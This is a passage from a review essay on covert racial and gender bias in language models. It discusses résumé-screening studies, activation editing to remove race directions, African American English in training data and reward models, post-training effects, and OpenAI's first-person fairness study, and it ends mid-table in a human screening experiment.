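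Newer work partly confirms these results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of seven models on the same hiring data. Five favoured women, and five showed effects linked to Black-sounding names. The effects were smaller, at 3 to 5 percent, and the models often did not mention them in their reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open, and sometimes speculated explicitly about an applicant's background.

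The preference may be weaker in the latest models, since Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model. But they used a fairly bare prompt, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts of that kind.

Instructions against bias are also unreliable in other experiments. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore race and gender only partly reduced their bias. It also made their answers less like the ones they gave when the prompt left out race and gender.

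### Howard and Georgetown

Models can often recover ethnicity and gender from a résumé even after employers delete the name, as they did in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the résumé experiment from Singapore. Karvonen and Marks tested college affiliation, a marker that many employers would want to keep. They removed the names and added a line about an alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, in half of the versions, and Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black, in the other half. The pairs match by city, with Howard and Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta.

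The open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The largest gap in this test and another with a very selective employer was 7.6 points. So a covert marker on a résumé without a name moved decisions in the same direction as a Black-sounding name did.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's activations instead of the prompt, using a method called affine concept editing. It moves every applicant's activations to the same position along the race direction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to all of them, which leaves the distance between any two applicants unchanged.

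The researchers first need that direction. They run the model on texts about two groups and average the activations for each, which gives r₁ and r₂. They subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary widely anyway don't dominate:

d = (r₁ − r₂) / σ

They then shrink d to a length of 1, which gives the direction u. An activation's position along u is its dot product with u: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. The target b is the midpoint between the positions of the two averages:

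b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

While the model reads an application, each activation v becomes

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

The bracket is the distance from the midpoint along u, and subtracting that much of u removes it.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but invented ones with two are enough to follow the steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average for white names, r₁ | | (6, 8) |
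| Average for Black names, r₂ | | (2, 2) |
| Difference | (6 − 2, 8 − 2) | (4, 6) |
| Divide by standard deviations of 1 and 2 | (4/1, 6/2) | (4, 3) |
| Shrink to length 1 | (4, 3) / 5 | u = (0.8, 0.6) |
| Midpoint | ½ (9.6 + 2.8) | b = 6.2 |

Suppose the same résumé produces the activations (6, 6.5) with a white name and (2, 3.5) with a Black one. Their positions along u are 8.7 and 3.7. The first is 2.5 above the midpoint of 6.2, so the edit subtracts 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1.5) and leaves (4, 5). The second is 2.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds (2, 1.5) and also leaves (4, 5). The rest of the model receives identical input for both and can't treat them differently. In a real model, the activations for two names also differ in other directions, and the edit doesn't remove those differences.

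Karvonen and Marks made this correction for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. They took the directions from short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues wrote for an earlier study. On the real résumés, the edit cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. They could test it only on four open models, not on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because it requires access to the model's activations.

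The edit reduced general ability only slightly in most of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B and 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In the realistic prompts, the edit also raised the share of applicants that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't explain all of this increase. Closing a 12-point racial gap and an equally large gender gap entirely by raising the groups that had done worse would lift the average by at most 12 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit seems to have also made this model more lenient with everyone.

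### A direction that works for more than one marker

The same edit also shrank the gap between the colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had built the race direction from names. Of their results, this one bears most on whether dialect is a special case. It suggests that names and colleges both feed into a common representation of race, which then affects the decision. If a model handled each marker separately, neutralising a direction built from names should have left its response to Howard unchanged.

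Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges signal more than race. Colleges also suggest prestige and region, and Morehouse is a men's college. Karvonen and Marks see the effect of the edit as their best evidence that race is involved, since removing a direction for race shouldn't remove a preference based on prestige. That argument is sound only if the direction represents race alone. Names also suggest class, so a direction built from names may partly represent class, in which case the edit would remove both.

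A second doubt is whether an arbitrary edit would also have shrunk the gap. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, controlled for this. In one test on a small model, editing the race representation lowered a measure of bias from 7.3 to 2.7, but deleting random directions lowered it to 4.0. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from disturbing the model, rather than from editing race specifically. The college result would be stronger with the same comparison.

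Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared directions from different markers more directly. They built one race direction from texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English, and another from texts by people who wrote once as themselves and once as a member of another race. They measured agreement by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine was between 0.58 and 0.84, so dialect and self-presentation lead to much the same direction. Part of the agreement may come from style, though, because someone posing as a Black writer might well imitate AAE.

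They used both directions in a version of the court test from the original dialect study. The table shows the change in conviction rate, in percentage points. For steering, this is the change for one unit of push towards "Black".

| Model | AAE instead of standard English | "Black" instead of "white" in the prompt | Steering with dialect direction | Steering with identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
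| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

The overt label made every model much less likely to convict, but steering the models along either race direction made every one more likely to convict. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar contrast between the word "Black" and AAE. The result fits the idea that training has taught models to be careful with the label without changing what they associate with the group.

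The first column counts against that reading, because actual text in AAE hardly changed the verdicts and slightly lowered the conviction rate in three of the four models. Cyberey and colleagues treat the effect of steering as a hidden risk that ordinary tests miss, but it may also be a response that ordinary dialect seldom triggers. They found many sentences for which the race the model inferred for the writer differed from the label in the data, which would weaken any effect of the text.

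Their evidence on gender is cleaner. They built a gender direction from sentences about typically male and female traits, then measured where first names fell along it. The positions closely followed the share of American babies with each name who were girls, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. Style can't explain this match, because names and descriptions of character share almost no wording. The models were also less likely to call a loan applicant a bad risk when the applicant had a more feminine name, or when the models were steered in the feminine direction.

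### Where the shared direction fails

Nguyen and Tan found much less carry-over. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on invented applicants for universities and jobs, with names that suggested one of four races. They looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that carries the name's influence on the decision. To check a candidate, they copied this part of the activations from one applicant to another and asked whether the decision came out as it would have with the other applicant's name. In Gemma, the best subspace passed in 85 percent of cases, where chance would give about half. (*Aligned but Blind* (2025) uses a related technique, activation patching, to test whether a model takes "black" to mean a race or a colour.)

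Giving every applicant the same average value in this subspace reduced Gemma's admissions bias from 13.5 to 5.8, on a scale from 0, where race never affects the decision, to 50. This also reduced bias in hiring, but random directions did almost as well in that test. The edit failed when the same admissions details appeared in a bulleted list, because the model then accepted 4 percent of applicants instead of 41. When race was stated outright, the edit did no better than replacing all the activations in that layer with their average. Nguyen and Tan conclude that a universal race representation "remains elusive".

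Karvonen and Marks may have had more success because their method differed. Their models were roughly five to ten times as large, and they edited a single race direction throughout the model. The subspace in Gemma 2B took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in one layer, and the search selected it because it reproduced decisions on one kind of prompt. A subspace that large is bound to include much that has nothing to do with race, such as how the model arrives at a "yes" on that prompt.

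The same experiment also tested names, though Nguyen and Tan don't dwell on the result. When only the name suggested race, Gemma admitted 62 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black ones. When the prompt stated the race and gave no name, it admitted 19 percent of white applicants and 57 percent of Black ones. A covert marker other than dialect therefore counted against Black applicants, while the overt label helped them. This result comes from one small model from 2024, and the sentence stating race ("They are also white") was an odd addition to an application. Llama 3.2 3B didn't share the pattern for names, and favoured Asian and Latino applicants over both Black and white ones.

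Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared overt and covert markers of race in medical notes. They trained separate probes on notes that state a patient's race and on notes that only hint at it, such as by mentioning an interpreter or a country of birth. They then translated each probe's direction into the words it makes more likely. The direct probes gave words like "Asian" and "African", while the indirect ones gave places such as Vietnam, Haiti and Moscow. (Russian was the most common language among the white patients.) The neurons linked to the two kinds of probe partly overlapped. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, tied to Chinese place names, appeared in both sets.

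When Hu and colleagues asked Llama to name the race of patients whose notes only hinted at it, it labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms eliminated that wrong label and made about 80 percent of the answers correct. Reversing the neurons tied to languages and countries worked less well. The task required the model to write a racial term, so the neurons that produce those terms had to be involved. The results therefore could but need not mean that hints act through the same neurons as explicit labels. Hu and colleagues describe the pathways for hints and labels as partly overlapping, which is as much as their evidence supports.

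The results therefore best support the view that different markers of race or gender lead to partly overlapping representations. The overlap is clearer for gender than for race, and it can depend on the format of the prompt. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the question for dialect, which is to derive a race direction from names or hobbies, neutralise it, and see whether the penalty for AAE disappears in the same model.

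### Inferences that leave the decision unchanged

A shared representation matters more if models often act on it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how expert a model takes a person to be, an inference closer to the hiring decision than group membership is. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activations for sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences by self-described experts. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B recommended 50 percent of applicants. Steering it along this direction towards expertise raised the share to 75 percent, and steering it away lowered the share to 25 percent.

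Fuentes and Mueller then changed the names on the same IT résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used. The expertise scores differed between racial and gender groups, but the hiring rates didn't differ significantly in any of their three models. Fuentes and Mueller argue that tests of behaviour alone underestimate bias. Their results could also mean that the differences in score are real but too small to change a decision, which would be more reassuring. With 111 résumés, the study could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The score also means different things in different models, since the applicants whom Llama 3 8B rejected often scored higher than those it accepted.

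*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal estimate of a user's intentions changed whether it refused the same request. This supports the idea that models act on what they infer about people, although a user's intentions are far more relevant to whether a model should refuse a request than race is to whether someone should get a job. The paper also reports that separately trained models represent their users in similar ways, so findings from small open models may apply to others. Nobody outside the companies can check this for the leading commercial assistants, because their activations are not public.

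## How training changes covert bias

A language model acquires its associations in training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Covert bias could come from either stage, and post-training could also remove, hide or reverse it.

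*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, through dozens of versions saved during training. It reports that the models acquire bias mainly in the earlier part of pretraining. The timing is approximate because the earliest versions often can't give a valid answer to a question.

### African American English in the training text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier built from tweets to search 12 public collections of pretraining text for African American English (AAE). AAE made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in each collection, excluding one limited to educational material. The share was 0.07 percent in C4, which was used to train T5, one of the models in the original dialect study.

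The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had flagged. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

Much of the AAE in C4 also poorly represents how people use the dialect. The native speakers thought that 51 percent of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to come from a person at all, and the rest included companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the documents classified as AAE shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers also judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed no better than chance on which ones.

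Developers usually filter pretraining text to remove toxic or low-quality documents. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English (AAE) than mainstream English. The two sets of documents weren't matched for content, so differences in topic or informality may explain part of the gap. The banned-word list used to build the C4 dataset removed a disproportionate amount of AAE, but it also removed many texts that native AAE speakers found offensive or stereotyped.

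The scarcity of AAE in training data is a poor explanation for the stereotypes on its own. A model trained on little AAE should assign its grammar a low probability, but that doesn't explain why the model would describe the writer as lazy. Hofmann and colleagues also found that larger models predicted AAE better but had stronger covert stereotypes. The stereotypes more likely come from the kind of text in which the dialect appears and from what other people write about its speakers. To confirm this, researchers would have to train models on different mixtures of text, which Deas and colleagues didn't do.

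### Reward models that prefer standard English

In post-training, many developers use a reward model, a second model that scores replies roughly as a human rater would, and train the assistant to produce replies that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They converted the prompts and replies into AAE using fixed grammar and spelling rules.

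After the conversion, the reward models chose the better reply about 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in standard English, but it scored the reply that gave away the PIN higher when the text was in AAE.

All 17 reward models also gave the converted replies lower scores than the originals, with effects (Cohen's *d*) between 0.44 and 1.03. But rule-based conversion can produce awkward sentences that no speaker would write, so Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets from the original dialect study. On these pairs, six models gave higher scores to standard English, nine gave higher scores to AAE and two showed no clear difference. The tweets weren't replies to anything, which makes them an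 unusual input for a reward model, but the result suggests that much of the large penalty came from the conversion.

Even when the prompt was in AAE, every reward model preferred a reply in standard English. This may suit many users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model scores the assistant's writing, so a low score for AAE teaches the assistant to avoid the dialect but doesn't directly teach it to judge people who use AAE.

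*Aligning to What?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about post-training because the researchers controlled the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 on several public sets of human preferences, once with extra rounds of training, and repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. The two models started with very different covert biases, and post-training changed those biases little, though Llama 3's shifted somewhat more. Hofmann and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

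### Llama 3 before and after post-training

*Aligned but Blind* reports that post-training can make one kind of bias worse. Its authors include Hofmann, from the dialect study, and Bai, from the word-association study. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts, which came in two matching forms.

One form of the prompt stated a stereotype, such as that "black" is more related to a grenade and "white" to a Walkman, and asked whether the model agreed. The other gave the model the two objects and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Some prompts replaced the objects with pleasant and unpleasant words, or with words for guilt and innocence.

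Post-training reduced agreement with stated stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent, but it raised the share of stereotyped pairings, such as "black" with "grenade", from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. A model with no preference would choose the stereotyped pairing 50 percent of the time.

Better instruction-following may explain part of both changes. Base models often ignore instructions or answer erratically, which pulls their results on a two-way choice towards 50 percent. A post-trained model with the same slight preference would score much higher if it applied that preference consistently.

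The researchers also replaced "black" and "white" with men's names such as DeShawn and Jake. The post-trained model then made the stereotyped pairing 38.5 percent of the time, so it gave the unfavourable word to the white name more often than to the Black one.

To test whether the smaller Llama 3 8B represented "black" and "white" as races or colours, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They copied the model's activations for the two words in the pairing task into a prompt asking whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. Their score is the average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the model favours the colour meaning.

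| Source of the copied activations | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in the pairing task | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same, after an instruction to treat them as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The post-trained model clearly treated the words as colours and the names as racial. The researchers conclude that post-training made it "blind" to race in ambiguous text, so its safeguards didn't activate. The evidence about the base model is weaker, because its scores for names and for colours are almost the same, even though a name like DeShawn has no colour meaning. The base model may be bad at answering the question, in which case its near-zero scores don't show that it represented both meanings.

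The researchers then tried to make the post-trained 8B model represent "black" and "white" as racial terms. They replaced its activations for the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white." Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. A useful control would be to insert activations from an unrelated phrase, since anything that made the answers more random would also move the rate towards 50 percent.

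Further training had a larger effect. After the model was trained on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, the figure fell to 42.4 percent. But the examples also taught the model about discrimination. In one, the target answer was that Black and white leaders face different expectations because of "societal biases". The model may therefore have learned to watch for unfairness as well as to recognise race.

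### Whether a colour association is racial bias

If the post-trained model reads "black" as a colour, its pairings may not be about people. The same doubt applies to the colour words in Bai and colleagues' association test. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B to consider the words purely as colours, it made the stereotyped pairing 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without the instruction. The patching results also suggest that the model reads "black" as a colour. Such evidence weakens the case that the 91.4 percent figure measures a view of Black people.

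*Aligned but Blind* answers this objection by defining an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the speaker claims to mean no harm. This definition makes sense for judging the effect on readers, since a user who had race in mind would get an answer that links Black people with weapons. The definition is less useful for predicting decisions, because such an association doesn't show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse.

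The result for names is more relevant to covert bias because a name is a covert marker, whereas "black" is either an overt label or a colour. In the same pairing task, the names produced the opposite preference, much as Black names raised hireability in Törnberg's ratings.

### Three explanations for the difference between markers

Recent models often treat Black names neutrally or favourably in hiring but still penalise AAE. Researchers have suggested three explanations, which make different predictions:

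| Explanation | Names | Hobbies, clubs and languages | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers correct what auditors test | No penalty in hiring tests, but stereotypes remain elsewhere | Bias remains, because few auditors test them | Bias remains until audits of dialect become common |
| A model must recognise the group before its safeguards act | Little penalty when the name clearly suggests a group | Less bias from strong hints than from faint ones | Bias remains when the model doesn't connect the dialect with race |
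| Post-training overshot, then settled | A penalty, then an advantage, then neither | The same path, if the correction is general | The same path, if the correction is general |

Törnberg proposes the explanation based on audits. A lower score for Lakisha than for Emily on the same application is easy to spot, while a penalty for dialect is harder to identify as racial. Developers may therefore have concentrated on names in hiring, which would explain why Black names raised scores for hireability in Törnberg's data but lowered them for self-discipline. However, Törnberg devised the explanation to fit those results, so they can't be used to test it.

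Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, provide some independent evidence in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They tested seven recent models on nine kinds of bias and measured the share of answers that followed a stereotype. This share averaged 0.73 for caste, which has one published benchmark by their count, and 0.61 for race, which has seven. The models refused to link negative descriptions with racial groups 13.6 percent of the time, but with accents only 1.7 percent of the time. This supports the idea that developers have paid less attention to ways of speaking than to race.

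The overall pattern is weak, though. Bias related to a person's country has one benchmark and gender bias has eight, yet both score 0.65. The correlation between number of benchmarks and score, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.54, which could be chance with only nine kinds of bias. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they can't establish cause. Most of their prompts also name the group, so their results provide little evidence about covert markers.

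Résumé experiments with other markers give mixed support to the idea that training corrects bias only for commonly tested markers. In Singapore, models ranked applicants who listed Malay or Tamil below those who listed Mandarin. This fits the idea if few auditors test for bias between these groups, though Mandarin may also be more useful at work there. But Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges. The idea doesn't explain this result, because audits of college affiliation are rare.

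### Testing the recognition explanation

The preference for Howard and Morehouse fits the recognition explanation better. A model that connects Howard with Black Americans could apply whatever it has learned about treating Black applicants, even if nobody trained it specifically on how to treat colleges. Haq and Saldías found that stating an identity made one model avoid a task much more often, while dialect had little such effect. The Singapore experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages and Malay and Indian applicants still did worse. The safeguards might cover only groups that are prominent in American debates, in which case recognizing a group isn't enough to trigger them.

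Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran a more direct test. They gave three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. Some stated the user's race, while others hinted at it through a first name, AAE or earlier chats by a real person. The researchers also asked each model to infer the user's race. This is how often the models answered "Black" when the user was meant to seem Black:

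| Information about the user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name, in three sets of names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier chats | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo never inferred that a user writing in AAE was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three. Its results for AAE were 4 and 8 percent higher than for standard English on two tasks and 8 percent lower on the third. Safeguards that depend on recognising race couldn't have acted here, which fits the explanation. But if OLMo didn't infer race, it must have been reacting to the dialect itself, so failing to recognise race can't be the whole cause of the gaps.

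The comparison between markers counts against the explanation. Llama recognised Black users from AAE more often than from names, so training should have reduced bias more for AAE. But dialect often changed the advice, while names usually made little difference. Earlier chats also generally made little difference, even though the models almost never inferred race from them.

The salary advice fits the explanation better. After adjustment for the complexity of the prompt's language, all three models suggested a higher salary when they inferred that the user was Black rather than white. The difference was $1,239 for GPT-5.2, $427 for Llama and $339 for OLMo. A safeguard that acts when the model recognizes the user's race could produce this result. However, OLMo's figure must come almost entirely from users who had stated their race, since OLMo inferred "Black" from hardly anything else.

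These inferences may not match what the models represent internally. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Gemma never named a user's race when asked, even when a probe could read it from the activations. Some of the figures could therefore be low because the models declined to guess.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each kind of information changed the answers from one prompt to the next. Names changed the answers in much the same way as stating the race did (correlation 0.84), while the changes caused by AAE resembled the others much less (0.49). The AAE prompts also had simpler wording by a standard readability formula, and readability affected the answers in every model and task.

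### Whether the correction overshot and settled

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training at first overcorrected for bias and that better methods later fixed the overcorrection. Their evidence comes mainly from three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap.

Other developers' models don't clearly follow this trend. Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured Black names and the later Llama 3.3 70B didn't, but it is also almost nine times as large. Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction, from no significant gap in Claude 3 Haiku to a gap of 0.70 percentage points in favour of Black names in the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. GLM-5.1, another recent model, also favoured Black names.

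Tests of dialect show no sign that training has overcorrected for bias. GPT-4 associated AAE with harsh adjectives in 2023, and all 19 models that Törnberg tested in 2026, including GPT-5, rated AAE users as less hireable. Overcorrection might describe how OpenAI's models treat names, but it doesn't explain why they treat dialect differently.

The audit explanation fits the widest range of results, but it has to allow for some spillover, because a model that has learned to treat Black names carefully may treat a college it associates with the same group the same way. Dialect seems to need a separate explanation, because models react to its grammar and tone even when they show no sign of having inferred race. None of these studies compared the same base model after post-training with and without examples about names, which would be a much better test.

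### Removing race or strengthening it

These accounts lead to opposite remedies. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the hiring gaps by neutralising the direction for race in the model's activations. *Aligned but Blind* recommends strengthening the model's representation of race and reports that doing so reduced stereotyped word pairings.

The remedies mostly address different problems. In hiring, the model had inferred race from a name or college and favoured Black applicants. Race was irrelevant to the decision, so removing it narrowed the gap between the groups. In the word task, the model apparently did not process "black" as a racial term, and it needed that meaning to detect that the pairing could be offensive. Removing race from the word task might leave only the colour association, and strengthening the race signal in hiring might widen the preference for Black applicants. Nobody has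 yet tried each remedy on the other task.

Removing or strengthening a model's internal representation of race can damage the model. In early trials, Gemma 3 could not give valid answers after Karvonen and Marks deleted its directions for race and gender, so they moved activations to a midpoint instead. Strengthening the representation of race throughout Llama 3 8B raised the share of questions on a stereotype benchmark that it failed to answer clearly from 0.7 percent to 16.8 percent. Limiting the change to early layers reduced this to 3.7 percent.

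For dialect, the two approaches do conflict. Strengthening a model's internal representation of race should help if the model penalises African American English (AAE) because dialect doesn't trigger its safeguards against racial bias, but removing that representation should help if the model infers race from AAE and applies a stereotype. Cyberey and colleagues' results suggest that strengthening could make the bias worse, since steering four models towards "Black" made all of them more likely to convict a defendant. If the penalty comes from the style of the text, neither approach would do much.

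Kondapally and colleagues used counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same rating when only the dialect changes. This narrowed the gaps between dialects for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated two versions side by side. An employer who tested such a model only on single applications could therefore miss bias that appears when the model ranks applicants against each other.

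## Evidence from real chats and from people who follow a model's advice

Almost all the results so far come from texts that researchers wrote or altered for a test. Such tests can isolate the effect of a marker, but they can't establish how often it matters in ordinary use, or whether a person who makes the final decision corrects for the model's bias. OpenAI has studied the first question using its users' chats with ChatGPT, and a team from two American universities has run an experiment on the second.

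### Replaying real chats under different names

Hiring audits test for bias against people whom a model evaluates. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) instead studies bias toward the person using the model, because people ask ChatGPT for help with their own résumés more often than they ask it to screen other people's. The two uses have little in common. When the researchers mixed 18,900 prompts about decisions such as loan approvals with an equal number of real chats, a program that groups texts by similarity separated the two sets almost perfectly, so results from one use may not hold for the other.

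The study used the user's first name as the marker. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user from earlier chats, most often the name, and at the time of the study it had a name available in about 15 percent of chats. The researchers took the first message from stored chats and had the model answer it again with different names in its memory. They used 30 common American names to test for gender, and 40 names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders to test for race. They dropped the few messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race.

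In one message from a public collection of chats, someone asked for five simple projects for "ece". When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested electrical and computer engineering projects 95 percent of the time. When the name was Ashley, it suggested early childhood education projects about half the time.

To protect privacy, OpenAI removed personal details from the chats and had GPT-4o, rather than a person, compare the replies. The researchers published only overall figures and short general descriptions, and the people who checked GPT-4o's judgements saw only public chats.

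For each message, GPT-4o read one reply to a user with a woman's name and one to a user with a man's name, without knowing which was which. It then judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers hid the names because GPT-4o, when shown them in early trials, called nearly every difference harmful, even with the labels swapped.

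Replies vary at random, so some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the pairs that go the other way:

rate = share of pairs that follow a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Suppose Ashley gets education projects half the time and Anthony gets them 5 percent of the time. The stereotyped pair occurs in 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5 percent of cases and the reverse in 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5 percent, so the rate for this message is the difference, 45 percent. If both users got education projects half the time, the two shares would be equal and the rate would be zero.

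### Rates by task and model

Most messages are less ambiguous than the one about "ece". The researchers compared about a million chats with a list of 66 common tasks in nine areas, such as employment, law and travel, and only about a third of the chats matched a task. For GPT-4o mini, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1 percent in every area.

Stereotypes were most common in open-ended writing tasks, and story writing had the highest rate. Of the six models, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. The study gives these rates only in a chart whose scale ends at 2 percent. In GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as the usual kind, so chance can't explain the pattern.

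GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random chats on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The ratings didn't differ significantly by gender or race, but there were slight differences in style. GPT-4o judged the reply to the woman's name to be in more everyday language in 53 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features like simple language, so this difference is uncertain.

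The rates for race were lower than those for gender, but they are also less reliable. Forty people judged each of about 50 pairs of replies per comparison, and their answers matched GPT-4o's much better for gender:

| Groups compared | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on the direction of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
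| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

A judge that agrees this poorly with people about Hispanic users could miss a stereotype that those users would notice.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four of the models before and after the main part of post-training. On a selection of tasks, the rate of gender stereotypes fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Before this training, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was named Melissa and one about chromosomes when the user was named Anthony. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The improvement is much larger than the one Hofmann and colleagues found for dialect, which fits the idea that post-training corrects responses to names more than responses to ways of writing.

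### What replaying a chat leaves out

OpenAI was studying its own product, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on the private chats. The company also used one of its own models to judge replies from the same model family, though judges from the Llama and Claude families agreed with people no better overall. The six models are several generations old.

The larger limitation is that the study changed only the name, so it can't detect bias related to what people write about or how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. A penalty for AAE, for example, would affect both replies equally. The low rates are good evidence about first names in ordinary chats but almost no evidence about other covert markers.

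Another test compared names with an overt label, the statement "I'm a woman" in the user's profile. Across 12 tasks, names and the label produced the most stereotypes in nearly the same tasks (correlation 0.98). The study's text reports lower rates for the label than for names, which would resemble the contrast in the dialect study. But the scale of the chart runs to 0.7 percent for the label and only 0.25 percent for names, which suggests the opposite. It is therefore unclear from this test whether overt or covert markers of gender have more effect.

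### People who screen with a biased adviser

In hiring, a person usually sees the model's advice before an applicant is rejected. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether human review corrects for a model's bias.

The study's 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, each screened candidates for up to four jobs. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided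 the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

All the candidates were men. Their names suggested their race, and so did their membership in groups such as a Black Student Union or a Mexican American heritage club. These memberships are partly overt labels, and the white candidates' student groups didn't mention race. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond if a name or hobby were the only hint.

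The advice came from simulated models. For a moderate bias towards white candidates, the researchers copied the preferences of three real embedding models, and they reversed those preferences for a moderate bias the other way. A severe bias meant recommending only one group. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how likely participants were to choose two white candidates and one other:

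| Advice | High-status jobs: advice for white | High-status jobs: mostly white chosen | Low-status jobs: advice for white | Low-status jobs: mostly white chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
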